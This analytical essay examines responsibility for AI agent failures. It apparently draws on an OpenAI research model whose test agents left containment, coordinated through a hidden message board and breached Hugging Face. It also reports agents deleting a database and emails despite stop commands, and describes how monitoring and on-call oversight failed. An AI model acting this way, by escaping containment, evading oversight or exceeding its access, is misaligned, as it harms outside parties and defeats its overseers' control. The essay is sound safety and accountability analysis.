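Most of the critics object mainly to the internet connection and the lack of isolation. OpenAI's experiment changed the model's instructions instead. Instructions affect whether a model tries to get out, and the experiment did not test what happens when it does. The result shows that the model's conduct depends heavily on what it is told. Critics can ask why OpenAI didn't tell it not to break into other companies, and OpenAI's defenders can reply that a well-behaved person does not need a written reminder.

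Changing the barriers would have a more predictable effect. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut the test off from the outside world altogether. The agents needed software from outside, but OpenAI could have copied it in beforehand. The breach would not have happened without a connection, whatever the model tried, and it also would not have happened if the model had never tried to leave.

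OpenAI's repairs in early July are a more realistic test of better barriers. The company closed the routes it knew about and wiped the message board, but the agents soon found another route and built another board. The but-for test fails here, as it does with interchangeable agents, because removing any one route changes nothing while others remain open.

### How responsible each factor was

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in "Responsibility and Blame" (2004). A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. A factor that is already decisive has *k* = 0 and scores 1, while one that is not a cause scores 0.

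Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of her six supporters could have changed the result, so each scores 1. If she wins by 11 to 0, five supporters would have to switch before any other became decisive, so each scores 1/6. The scores in the close election add up to 6, so they are not shares of a whole.

Suppose a breach requires a model that will attempt it and at least one of *n* open routes. The model scores 1 because there would be no breach without it. A route becomes decisive only if somebody first closes the other *n* − 1, so each route scores 1/*n*. With four open routes, each scores 1/4.

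These figures depend on whether an investigator lists the open routes separately or together. Listed separately, they make the model look four times as responsible as any one human fault, and the gap grows as the company leaves more routes open. A company with 20 open routes could point out that each scores only 1/20. An investigator could just as well list all the routes as one factor, "poor containment", which would score 1, the same as the model, because removing it prevents the breach.

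The models' scores can be diluted in the same way. If two models each could and would have carried out the breach, each scores 1/2. Cybernetic Forests complains that the phrase "1,200 agents" obscures the fact that they were largely one model, run repeatedly. If any of the 700 attackers could have carried out the breach alone, each agent scores 1/700, but the model they share still scores 1.

| How the investigator lists the factors | Model side | Containment side |
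|---|---|---|
| One willing model, one open route | 1 | 1 |
| One willing model, four open routes | 1 | 1/4 for each route |
| One willing model, "poor containment" | 1 | 1 |
| Two willing models, four open routes | 1/2 for each model | 1/4 for each route |
| 700 willing agents, "poor containment" | 1/700 for each agent | 1 |

The measure therefore cannot settle the dispute, because people who disagree about the cause will also disagree about how to list the factors. A reasonable rule is to group together whatever one party could have fixed with one decision. By that rule, "poor containment" should usually count as one factor, since OpenAI could have refused to run the tests until somebody had isolated them properly. The 700 agents should count as one model, since nobody can retrain them separately.

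An additional fault lowers the score of the others only when the faults are alternatives, like several open doors into one room. If the faults are in successive layers of defence, all of which have to fail before anything goes wrong, repairing any one layer would prevent the failure, so each fault scores 1 however many there are. CrowdStrike's first five missing checks were faults of this second kind, but the openings that OpenAI closed in early July were more like open doors. In its report, OpenAI recommends several independent layers for the future. If it builds them and a breach still occurs, each person who let a layer fail will be fully responsible on this measure.

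Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, to allow for what a person knew. Blame is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, averaged over the situations she thought possible. For example, an engineer might leave a route open, certain that a model will try to use it. If she thinks it equally likely that hers is the only open route or that there is one other, her blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 3/4. If she instead puts the chance that a model will try at one in ten, her blame falls to 0.075. Her degree of responsibility would be the same in both cases. On this definition, much of the argument over OpenAI depends on how likely its staff should have considered an escape attempt by a model.

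### The reruns that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could find out how much the model mattered by running the test again, whereas other people's opinions of the breach are unlikely to settle the question. The new test would use a replica of Hugging Face and have no connection to the internet. OpenAI would first run the research model in the setting of early July, then Sol, then a model from another company, with the same exercises, time limits and number of runs. It would then keep the research model and change one part of the setting at a time, by using the commercial instructions, removing the unsolvable exercises or removing the message board. Observers should count attempts to leave the task as well as successes, because strong barriers could stop a bad model's attempts from succeeding.

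They would also need to repeat the whole test several times for each combination, because 700 agents that read one another's messages are not 700 independent observations. If the first agent to find a way out had run out of time an hour earlier, the rest might never have followed. A single repeat could not show whether a better result came from a safer model or from chance.

If every model tried to break out about equally often in the July setting, Klonick, Khlaaf and Newport would have the better case. If only the research model did, and it kept trying under the commercial instructions, the model would be the main difference. A mixed result is more likely, and it might not be possible to divide the cause between the model and the setting. Suppose that 10% of the research model's runs left the task in the July setting, compared with 0.5% of Sol's, and that the commercial instructions cut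 the research model's figure to 0.1%. Switching to Sol would prevent 95% of those departures, and switching to the commercial instructions would prevent 99%. These figures add up to 194%, so they cannot be shares of the cause. In that case the combination of model and setting caused the breach, and neither could be singled out as mostly to blame.

Only OpenAI can run the most important of these tests. It told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers could not use it. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has attacked another company, but it also prevents anyone from checking OpenAI's account of how the model behaves. A smaller step would be to publish the number of runs for each model in July, which would at least let readers calculate a rate from Sol's 5%.

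OpenAI made both the research model and the environment that failed to contain it, so even a clear experimental result would mostly divide the fault within OpenAI, between those who trained the model and those who built the test. The same kind of experiment at Anthropic could shift some of the fault between companies, because Anthropic trained the models but ran the tests with Irregular.

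## When failing to supervise a machine is a fair charge

OpenAI also had staff on call who could have stopped its agents. When an automated system fails, somebody usually says that a human should have caught it. They are claiming that a person could have prevented the failure and had good enough grounds to try. Automation tends to make both claims less likely to be true.

### Why watching is harder than doing

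Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, that the more advanced an automated system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which often includes emergencies. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, but skills fade when people don't use them.

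The operator also needs to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm has to act without that background, a problem known as being "out of the loop".

Asking the operator to watch constantly doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention to a display where little happened for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help either, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace constant watching, but too many at once confuse the operator, and somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. Supervision is also difficult when a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people. Bainbridge called supervising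 such a computer "an impossible task", since staff cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can affect even someone who has all the relevant information on the screen. The habit often makes sense. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 changes that a coding agent proposes are safe. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time. Spending five minutes on each change to find the bad one would take about 83 hours. An employer who allows ten hours for the review has in effect chosen automatic approval.

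Bainbridge was most concerned with systems that nobody can simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight. Much software is easier to stop, and she thought a machine should shut itself down wherever this is simple and cheap. For failures that take only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. When a failure happens that fast, the fault lies with whoever decided to rely on a human supervisor.

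### The pilots of Air France 447

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) introduced that term for operators who, like the subpostmasters, take the blame anyway. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but Elish argues that an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to two fairly junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated Airbus aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which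 is how to recover from a stall, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, which made the correct move seem like a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators named the frozen sensors, the aircraft's feedback to the crew, and the crew's training and responses as causes. Elish found that American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was beginning to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

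The coverage was one-sided, but the pilots did make the fatal error. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react, and they also had formal authority over the aircraft. They lacked practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they could not have acquired it in four minutes. So before calling someone a moral crumple zone, one should identify what they lacked and who could have provided it. For these pilots, that includes whoever decided how to train them.

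### Four conditions for a fair charge

It is fair to blame a supervisor for failing to stop a machine only if she had:

1. information about what the system was doing, in a form she could understand;
2. time to act between the first sign of trouble and the point after which nobody could prevent the harm;
3. authority to stop the system, with a control that worked and the skill to use it;
4. reason to think that the system needed stopping.

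A supervisor who lacked the time or authority to intervene could not have prevented the failure, so her inaction was not a but-for cause of it. If she lacked information about the problem or a reason to act, she had no grounds to intervene, even if pressing a button would have prevented the harm.

A supervisor can have information without having a reason to act on it. The Therac-25 operators saw every error message, but they had already seen dozens of harmless ones. How strong a reason a supervisor needs depends on the costs. If stopping the system costs *C* and would prevent a failure costing *L*, she should stop it once the probability of failure exceeds *C*/*L*. When a pause costs £10,000 and a breach £1 million, she should stop the system once the chance of a breach exceeds 1%, well before she is sure one will happen.

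*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list of conditions for effective supervision. A supervisor needs causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). The first two largely overlap with the four conditions above. The last shows why an ineffective supervisor may still deserve blame. Someone who can't be bothered to look at the screen is useless as a supervisor, and people should blame him for not bothering. Employers have some influence even over a supervisor's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that better-designed work could make supervisors more likely to want to do it well.

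Supervisors seem to notice when they lack a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and OpenAI used it in its summary of the Hugging Face breach. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that putting a person "in the loop" does not achieve such control, since that person might only press a button when a light comes on. The paper sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people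 who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

These conditions apply to a system and everyone behind it, while the four conditions apply to one person at one moment. A case can therefore meet one set but not the other. An automatic cut-out that acts in a thousandth of a second could be under meaningful human control although nobody has time to intervene. Conversely, an engineer might have been able to stop OpenAI's agents, and be at fault for not doing so, even though the agents no longer responded to OpenAI's reasons.

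Tracing also corrects a weakness in the four conditions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Likewise, a supervisor who has muted an alarm cannot excuse herself by saying she heard nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make this check possible. If a condition was missing through no fault of the operator, responsibility may pass to the people who should have provided it, which in a company usually means the employer.

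### The alarms at Target

In November and December 2013, criminals stole the financial and personal data of up to 110 million customers of the American retailer Target, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings" from its security software, according to the committee's staff, quoted in Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014). The staff relied on information that others had already reported, so their account of what happened inside the company is not independent.

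Target had the information and time to act. According to Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, Target later found alerts in its logs from 30 November and 2 December, before the intruders began sending card data out of its network. The company could surely have disconnected the affected machines, although the person who first saw the alerts may not have had permission to do so.

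It is harder to say whether an individual analyst had reason to act. The software could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had reportedly turned this feature off. Most of the software's customers are said to have done the same, because it sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and interrupted email and web traffic. If so, analysts at these companies had learned to expect false alarms.

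Suppose a company's software raises 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Five analysts working eight hours can check 240. If nothing marks the one real alert as urgent, they have a 24% chance of checking it. If a second real alert arrives on another day, their chance of checking at least one of the two is still only about 42%. An analyst who never reached either alert has done nothing wrong. The employer is at fault for buying the software without hiring enough people to check its alerts. If the software had ranked each alert as the most serious of its day and an analyst had closed them unread, the analyst would be at fault.

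Choosing between these accounts of Target would require knowing how many alerts its staff received and who saw these particular ones. The charge against the company does not depend on the answer, because once it had turned off automatic deletion, it was relying on people to respond quickly and had to make sure that they could.

### OpenAI's alert of 27 June

OpenAI's staff did more than Target's, because they investigated. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network on 27 June 2026. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to be stopped, and two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

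The responders had information and plenty of time. They also had some reason to stop, since agents meant to work alone should not be exchanging messages. In their defence, the test was for hacking, so an alert about hacking would have seemed less alarming than usual. But OpenAI could have paused the test and restarted it later, so even a modest chance of a serious failure justified a pause. On this evidence, the advice showed poor judgement.

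It is less clear whether the staff had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI reports only that they gave advice, and it has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run. The staff may also have lacked important facts. As early as late May, another team had seen instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Agents had gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June, the day before the alert, but OpenAI does not say whether the responders knew this at the time.

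On-call staff had identified the message board a week before the service crashed on 4 July. When OpenAI opened a security incident after the crash, the leaders in charge of the response either did not know about the board or did not grasp its significance. The employer is as responsible as the individual for passing such findings on, and OpenAI's plan to define who must join a response suggests that its rules had been unclear.

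A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's repairs in early July failed within days, and they would probably have failed a week earlier too. The late-May warning may have been a better opportunity to prevent it. According to OpenAI, the research agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been in training while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. If somebody had closed both in May, those agents might have learned different behavior.

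OpenAI writes in its summary of the incident that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the full report that they "could have". "Should have" is a fair criticism of the company, but nobody has published enough to justify applying it to the person on call.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because the company took a week to learn that its agents had carried out the breach. The software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. An alert would also achieve little if people responded as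 they did on 27 June.

OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts deals with that problem more directly. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

A quick response is possible. On 28 July, monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. But this was a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so the institute's staff had much more reason to expect trouble than OpenAI's staff had in June.

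### How supervision fails as agents gain autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in 695 incidents involving agents in real use. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for agent products, an "agentic" tag and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then removed duplicates and cases that involved no real agent, caused no actual harm or did not arise between an agent and the people around it.

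Two of the researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They coded autonomy as low if a person was involved at each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent led the work while people only delegated, approved or observed. As a check, they independently coded the same 139 incidents. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure. (Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect.)

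All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, across 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy incidents. Five of them are directly relevant to whether a supervisor could have stepped in. The table shows shares of the incidents at each level, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People could not see what the agent was doing | 4% | 8% |
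| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 25% | 16% |
| People saw the failure but had no time to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| People could not easily pause or limit the agent | 10% | 15% |
| Somebody tried to take back control and failed | 6% | 7% |

The largest change is in how much time a supervisor has to step in. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. It would be unfair to blame a person for failing to step in that quickly, though one can ask who gave the agent access to the backups.

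In other incidents, people had time to intervene but no control that worked. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting her email and used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. She knew what it was doing and had both the reason and the right to stop it, but the agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 messages.

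Many companies respond to such cases by requiring a person to approve important actions, but Wang and colleagues found that this can fail too. An agent may skip the approval step, or the step may be missing for the one action that matters. An agent may also inherit the approver's permissions, as Wang and colleagues believe Kiro did at AWS. Or the person may come to approve everything, which is automation bias.

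The percentages don't measure how often systems fail in everyday use, and Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences in their counts. Journalists report dramatic failures and never hear of those that a supervisor stopped. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of those with high autonomy are recent, so the comparison is partly between old and new products. The search also missed some incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had left out, 23 belonged in the study, which implies about 230 missing incidents in total. Still, the growth in failures that left no time to intervene is what one would expect when agents complete more work between human checks.

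### Testing whether a supervisor could have succeeded

Neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step or whether anyone could undo the result. Investigators need these facts to judge a supervisor. They also need to know when the first sign of trouble appeared on her screen, how many other alerts she had, when she opened the relevant alert and when the harm became irreversible. If she would have needed ten minutes to notice, understand and stop the problem, but the harm was irreversible after two, the charge is unfair. The log should also show whether any stop command took effect. Companies can test this in advance by sending a stop command during normal operation.

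An investigator could turn Reason's substitution test into an experiment to find out whether a competent person would have recognised the problem, which logs cannot show. People with the same training would see the same screens and alerts, at the same speed, without knowing how the case ended. Some would see the shift that went wrong, and others would see an ordinary one, to check whether people also stop the machine when nothing is wrong. If most people stop the real failure and let the ordinary work continue, it is fair to criticise the supervisor who did not stop it. If none of 30 people shown the failure stops it in time, the true success rate is very probably below 10%, and the employer gave its supervisor a job that hardly anyone could do.

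Such a trial would have to last hours, because Bainbridge's half-hour limit would not show up in a ten-minute exercise. Volunteers who know they are in a trial will also be more alert than someone on a quiet night shift, so the result would overstate how well people supervise machines. Unannounced drills during normal work would be more realistic.

OpenAI could run a version of this test with the alert of 27 June. It would show the alert to on-call engineers from other companies, with the names changed so that nobody recognised the case, and ask whether they would stop the run. One group would see only what OpenAI's responders saw, and another would also be told about the internet access that a different team had seen in May. If most of the first group chose to stop the run, OpenAI's responders made a mistake that their peers would have avoided. If only the second group did, the fault lies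 mainly with the company for not telling its responders about the access.

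## How people divide blame between humans and machines

An investigator with the logs can work out whether a supervisor had time to stop a machine. Most other people rely on somebody's description of the failure, and they may blame a person who could not have prevented it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), people blamed drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

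Psychologists study how people assign blame by giving different groups versions of a short story that differ in one detail, then asking who was at fault. These experiments can test the claim that talk of machine agency leads people to excuse companies, though they cannot establish who is really to blame.

### An AI that hacks a bank

Most of this research concerns cars, robots or medicine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to examining a security failure. It reports five studies with participants recruited online in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a man asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

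Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how far it could foresee the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without it. Each party had its own scale, so the ratings need not add up to 100.

In the first study, 50 people rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 on average and Brown's at 42.2. They rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45. When asked to explain their ratings, people most often mentioned intention or foresight (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and norm-breaking (18%). Causal ratings for Brown varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

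The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. Brown ordered it to hack the bank, asked only for money, or mentioned that he hoped to fund a political campaign without asking for anything. In the last version, the AI decided to seek money to increase its own influence. The third study reversed the roles: an AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

| What happened in the story | Brown as cause | AI as cause | Brown's blame | AI's blame |
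|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hacking, AI did it | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Brown asked for money, AI chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.1 | 78.2 | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| AI ordered the hacking, Brown did it | 84.4 | 56.3 | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| AI asked for money, Brown chose hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | 93.9 | 25.9 |

Participants' ratings depended a good deal on who chose the crime. When Brown ordered the hacking, they rated him as more of a cause than the AI, although the AI carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI higher. Letting the AI also choose its own goal made no significant difference. Brown's ratings stayed near 50 even when he had asked for nothing, perhaps because he was the only human in the story they could blame.

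When Brown ordered the hacking, people gave him 39 more points of blame than the AI, although they thought the losses were about equally unlikely without him (24.0) and without the AI (21.8). They were therefore not simply applying the but-for test, which bases blame on whether the losses would have happened without each of them. If readers judge real incidents in the same way, they will accept Amazon's phrase "user error" if they think the engineer chose to delete the environment, but not if they think Kiro did.

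### The same act by a person and by a machine

In the role-swapped stories, people judged Brown more harshly than an AI that did the same thing. He received 20 more points of blame when he both chose to hack the bank and did it, and 40 more when he hacked it on orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

This comparison is weaker than one within a single study, because the researchers recruited new people for the role-swapped stories instead of assigning everyone at random. The new group was on average seven years older. The reporting also has small errors. For example, the second study recruited 159 people but has a reported final sample of 162. Neither problem is likely to explain gaps as large as these.

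An earlier experiment found a similar difference. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about "Jarvis", an employee, a company or a robot that used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Participants thought the act about equally wrong in each case, but when the pollution made local people ill, they blamed the robot less than the employee or the company.

Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when heavy rain prevented any harm. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew of the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when someone is really hurt, people look for a human who is responsible. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a serious breach should make it harder for a company to blame its machine.

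Other studies have had different results. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, whether or not the situation was difficult. In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The setting may explain some of these differences, since people may expect a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver but not expect the same of a robot farmhand.

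Blame also depends on whether there is someone else to blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) described cars with a main driver and a backup driver who could take over. In some stories, only the backup driver made a mistake, by wrongly taking over and killing a pedestrian. People blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human (53.4) or a machine (49.8).

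In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. People blamed a machine less if it shared the car with a human. A machine acting as main driver scored 68.0 for blame when its backup was another machine but 57.2 when its backup was a person, although it had done the same thing. These scores combine ratings of the car and of its manufacturer, so having a human in the car may have reduced blame for the company too.

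Awad and colleagues predicted that the public would react too weakly to faults in semi-autonomous cars. One of them, Iyad Rahwan, thought that "perhaps the courts" would too, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. As real-world evidence, they cite press coverage of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which repeated an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a film. That is only one crash, but it fits Elish's account of the moral crumple zone. In both the experiment and the news coverage, the presence of a human drew blame away from the machine and its maker, without requiring anyone to call the machine an agent.

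In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about therapy that ended badly. When a human therapist had shown little or moderate empathy, people blamed the therapist more than the supervisor. When the therapist was an AI, they blamed the AI and its supervisor about equally. A manager may therefore be better protected from blame when the employee is a human than when an AI does the work.

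### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking. The developer knew from its own tests that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other version, the AI chose to hack while Brown had left it running to go and buy groceries, and the developer had not tested it properly.

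People blamed the developer heavily in both versions, giving it 77.8 in the first and 82.2 in the second. In the second version the AI received 68.5 and Brown 36.4. (The main text of the paper repeats the fifth study's results in place of the fourth's, so these figures come from its appendix. A sentence in the discussion also seems to say that the AI received the most blame here, which the appendix contradicts.)

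Brown's ratings were lower when the story included a developer than in the equivalent story without one. His causal rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1 and his blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4, even though he was now also at fault for leaving the AI unattended. The AI's causal rating did not fall significantly (from 79.5 to 73.3). Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects only how people judge the other humans, but their analysis does not establish this, because the drop in Brown's ratings was not significantly larger than the drop in the AI's.

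When the story included a developer, participants also thought the losses were more likely to have happened without Brown (57.4, up from 41.0). They may have reasoned that if a company sells a dangerous system to millions of people, someone else will soon trigger it.

The fifth study left out the developer and divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, the tool's causal rating was 78.4, the language model's was 68.7, and Brown's was only 25.0, about half of what it had been when the story described the AI as a single system. When Brown ordered the hacking himself, dividing the AI did not lower his rating, which was 88.7.

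Logically, the split should have made no difference to Brown. He gave the same instruction, and dividing one necessary step into two doesn't change anyone's score on the formal measure of degree of responsibility. People may spread responsibility over all the parties named in a story, or the new story's explanation of how AI agents work may have drawn attention away from Brown. In either case, a lawyer might reduce the blame on a careless user by describing the machine's parts in detail.

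### Whether talk of machine agency excuses companies

Heidy Khlaaf accused OpenAI of using talk of autonomous models to escape responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies in general could "evade blame by attributing failures to their AI 'agent'". This would work only if people blame the company less when they blame the machine more.

The fourth bank study is evidence against a simple version of the charge. People blamed the AI a good deal and its developer even more. They did not blame the developer less when the AI had more autonomy. But the developer's conduct also differed between the two versions, so the study does not isolate the effect of autonomy.

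A bigger limitation is that readers learned from the story that the developer had been negligent. A company that says its AI acted alone is unlikely to disclose that it skipped the safety tests. In the studies without a developer, participants could not blame one, and some of them gave a fair amount of blame to a man who had only talked about his plans. A company might avoid more blame by being left out of the story than through any description of its machine.

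The bank stories also varied what the AI did, but the charge is about how people describe it. Testing the charge requires two descriptions of the same events. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020) used this method and found that people gave an AI more responsibility for a picture when the researchers described it as an artist rather than a tool. But credit for art may work differently from blame for harm.

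*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) comes closest to varying the wording of a news story. Petersen and Almor told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose medical advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure, while in the other the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. They report that the first wording made students hold the company behind the chatbot less responsible, and they call such language dangerous.

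The averages do not show the reported effect. The company scored 72.1 when the wording made the AI an agent and 69.3 when it made the AI a tool, a small difference in the opposite direction. The reported effect comes from a regression that let the influence of wording vary with people's experience of AI. In such a model, the main figure for wording applies only to people at one level of experience. The study was also small, with about 60 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more between the averages.

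In a larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 people read articles about AI written in either human-like or plain language. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The results favoured the hypothesis that the wording did not affect any of the three rankings.

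To check whether a single session could change people's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but they ranked users and developers much as before. These rankings may therefore be hard to change with any reading material, which makes the null result for wording less reassuring. The articles also discussed AI in general, not the harms that people judged. Hou and colleagues add that hearing the tested wording for years might have an effect that a single session does not.

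### When people cannot blame the machine

A person who blames the machine may then have to decide who should bear the machine's share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two of four stories and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. In one story, an AI deleted a business's data.

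Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One of them reasoned in the way that critics of the companies fear, giving the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and seeing no reason to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

The researchers then told all the participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it. For a story about a leaked manuscript, three participants had first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

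| Participant | Victim | Company | User | What happened to the AI's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of it |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and user took it, plus 10 points of the company's share |

If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed an AI (73%) gave some of that fault to the wrong party. If everyone's share only needs to grow in proportion, only 26 of 95 answers (27%) put too much on the victim or the user, or about 7% of the study's 389 valid answers. Some of these 26 may reflect a change of mind rather than the AI's removal from the list, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on it.

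This is better evidence for the charge than the experiments on wording, because some companies received less of the fault than they would have if people had counted the AI's share as theirs. Meier and colleagues also found that people who blamed one party more blamed the other less. But most of the mock jurors did not blame the AI at all, and the study does not show that describing it as an agent would have led more of them to blame it.

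In all these experiments, participants read an account they can trust. When it states that the AI acted "autonomously", nobody disputes it, whereas in the AWS case that was the main point of disagreement. Participants also decide alone, within minutes, and their answers have no consequences. The results are fairly good evidence of how people first react to a short news report, but weaker evidence of how a jury would decide after hearing both sides and arguing about the case.

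### An experiment on wording and omission

A better experiment would randomly assign readers to one of four descriptions of the same incident, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. Each description would include either "the agent decided to delete the database" or "the company's software deleted the database", and would either mention or omit that the company had removed a step requiring a person's approval. Readers would then rate how much blame the user, the company and the agent each deserved.

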